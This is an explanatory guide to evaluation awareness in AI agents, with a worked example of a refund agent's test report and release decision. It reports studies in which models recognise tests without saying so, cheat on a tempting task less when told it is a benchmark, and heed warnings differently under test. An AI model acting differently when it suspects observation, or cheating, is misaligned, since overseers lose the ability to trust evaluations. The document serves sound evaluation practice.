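Newer models are generally better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of both. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did best within their family. On a 2025 benchmark with different records, the highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents. Scores in the 2026 study also depended on which model had written the real-use conversations. Comparisons of test and live records should therefore use the same agent in both,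 or they may partly measure a difference in style.

A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognized the test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

### Which way recognition changes behaviour

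Hsu and Arnesen tested whether coding agents respected warnings they came across during a task. All six models did so less often in the test than in comparable live work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. One might expect the opposite, that a model would behave better when it suspects a test.

The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to explain the result. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting planted malicious instructions, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. In a further experiment, telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose improved the results substantially, and telling them the wrong one worsened them substantially.

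The live cases were only roughly matched to the test, so part of the gap may reflect different tasks. OpenAI reports that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in live use, so the test scores were still useful for comparing models.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment on the effect of telling agents that their environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The experiment added one line saying this to a task that tempts agents to cheat. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 53%, down from 57%. The experiment used only one environment, chosen because it was likely to show an effect.

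Developers publish less about how much awareness of a test changes a model's behavior than about how often models notice tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic says little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell in which direction to correct the audit's results.

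The refund shop's owner can measure the effect by running her 200 requests again with a line stating that this is a test, then comparing the results request by request. A large change in either direction means that the agent's behaviour depends on whether it identifies its situation as a test. No change is weaker evidence that its behaviour doesn't depend on this, because the agent may have already identified the test without the added line. She should also remove clues such as order numbers that begin with "TEST", which would reveal a test to the agent as easily as to a classifier.

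Some clues come from the task itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes these from clues in the environment and suggests they may be unavoidable when a test concerns high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to a model. A customer who demands a refund for 10,000 jugs will look suspicious however realistic the order database is. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out that even a test that completely fools the agent can mislead the owner if it doesn't resemble the place where she will use the agent. For example, a convincing imitation of a furniture shop would be a poor test of an agent meant for her shop, which sells jugs.

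### A one-page report

The owner can put the results on one page, completed here for the refund agent.

| Dimension | Distance between demonstration and shop | Loss on its own (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Input source | 1.00: the presenter used no input as it arrived | 6 points (3 to 9) |
| State freshness | 0.75: every demonstrated run started warm | 4 points (1 to 7) |
| Failures | 0.40 among requests with a fault: the presenter staged only timeouts | 3 points (1 to 5) |
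| Prompt selection | 0.30 between the kinds of request | 8 points (4 to 12), for wording and missing facts |

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| All four conditions live | 61% success (54% to 67%), a loss of 27 points (21 to 33) |
| Untested kinds of request | About 3% of traffic is of kinds absent from the log sample; no requests from a holiday sale |
| Test recognition | Results with and without the line that announces a test |
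| Decision | Simple refunds only, with an employee approving each payment |
| Measure again | 1 March 2027, or after any change to the model, its instructions, the tools or the returns policy |

The form needs both the distance and loss columns because the row with the largest distance isn't the one with the largest loss. The loss for prompt selection doesn't include the effect of the mix of requests, because the 200 test requests already matched the shop's mix.

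The owner has no clear way to tell when the entry for untested kinds of task is complete, but she can list the kinds she knows she left out. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that software engineers have no widely accepted measure of when tests cover enough of an agent's behaviour. It also cites evidence that only 7% to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover matters such as security, speed and recovery from faults.

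The form needs a date because its results expire. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that evidence of reliability is valid only while operating conditions stay materially the same, and that any change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow requires new tests of the parts it affects. The date lets readers allow for changes that nobody announces, such as new kinds of customer request.

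### Stopping a release or narrowing it

Some failures do much more harm than others, so the owner can't decide what to do from the overall 61%. If the agent passes a request to an employee unnecessarily, the shop loses a few minutes. If it sends the wrong amount, the shop may not get the money back. She therefore divides the 200 joint results by kind of request and counts wrong payments separately.

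| Kind of request | Successes | Success rate | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple refund | 68 of 80 | 85% | 0 |
| Changed order | 31 of 50 | 62% | 6 |
| Disputed charge | 11 of 30 | 37% | 9 |
| Unclear request | 12 of 40 | 30% | 3 |
| Total | 122 of 200 | 61% | 18 |

At 1,000 requests a month, 18 wrong payments in 200 would become about 90 a month, so the owner should not release the agent to all customers. But the wrong payments fall within kinds of request that someone can recognise before the agent acts, so she can limit the release to simple refunds. If the errors had been scattered among requests that looked just like the successful ones, she could not keep those requests from the agent and should not release it at all.

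The owner should stop the release if there is a defect in the safeguards, such as a double payment after a lost confirmation, even if it appears only once. She should also stop it if she can't verify payments independently of the agent's own messages, since she couldn't measure the success rate. If live results fall well outside the forecast, she should send all requests back to employees until she knows why.

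Other results are reasons to limit the release. Employees can handle the kinds of request that weren't tested. If the agent fails mainly when its records are old or the payment service is down, software can detect those conditions and hold the request. A wide interval is a reason to release to fewer customers and keep measuring. If the agent behaves differently when told it is being tested, the owner can still use the test results to compare versions, but she needs live evidence to estimate the success rate. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) similarly recommends keeping a test that models recognise but limiting the claims drawn from it.

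Even the narrow release needs an employee to approve payments at first. There were no wrong payments in 80 simple refunds, but the true rate could still be nearly 4%, or about 15 of the shop's 400 simple refunds each month.

The owner also has to test the filter that decides which requests count as simple. The shop receives about 150 disputed charges a month. If the filter misses a tenth of them, 15 will reach the agent, and at the error rate found in testing, it will send the wrong sum in four or five. For the narrower release, the owner therefore needs the agent's success rate on all the requests the filter lets through, including those it should have stopped.
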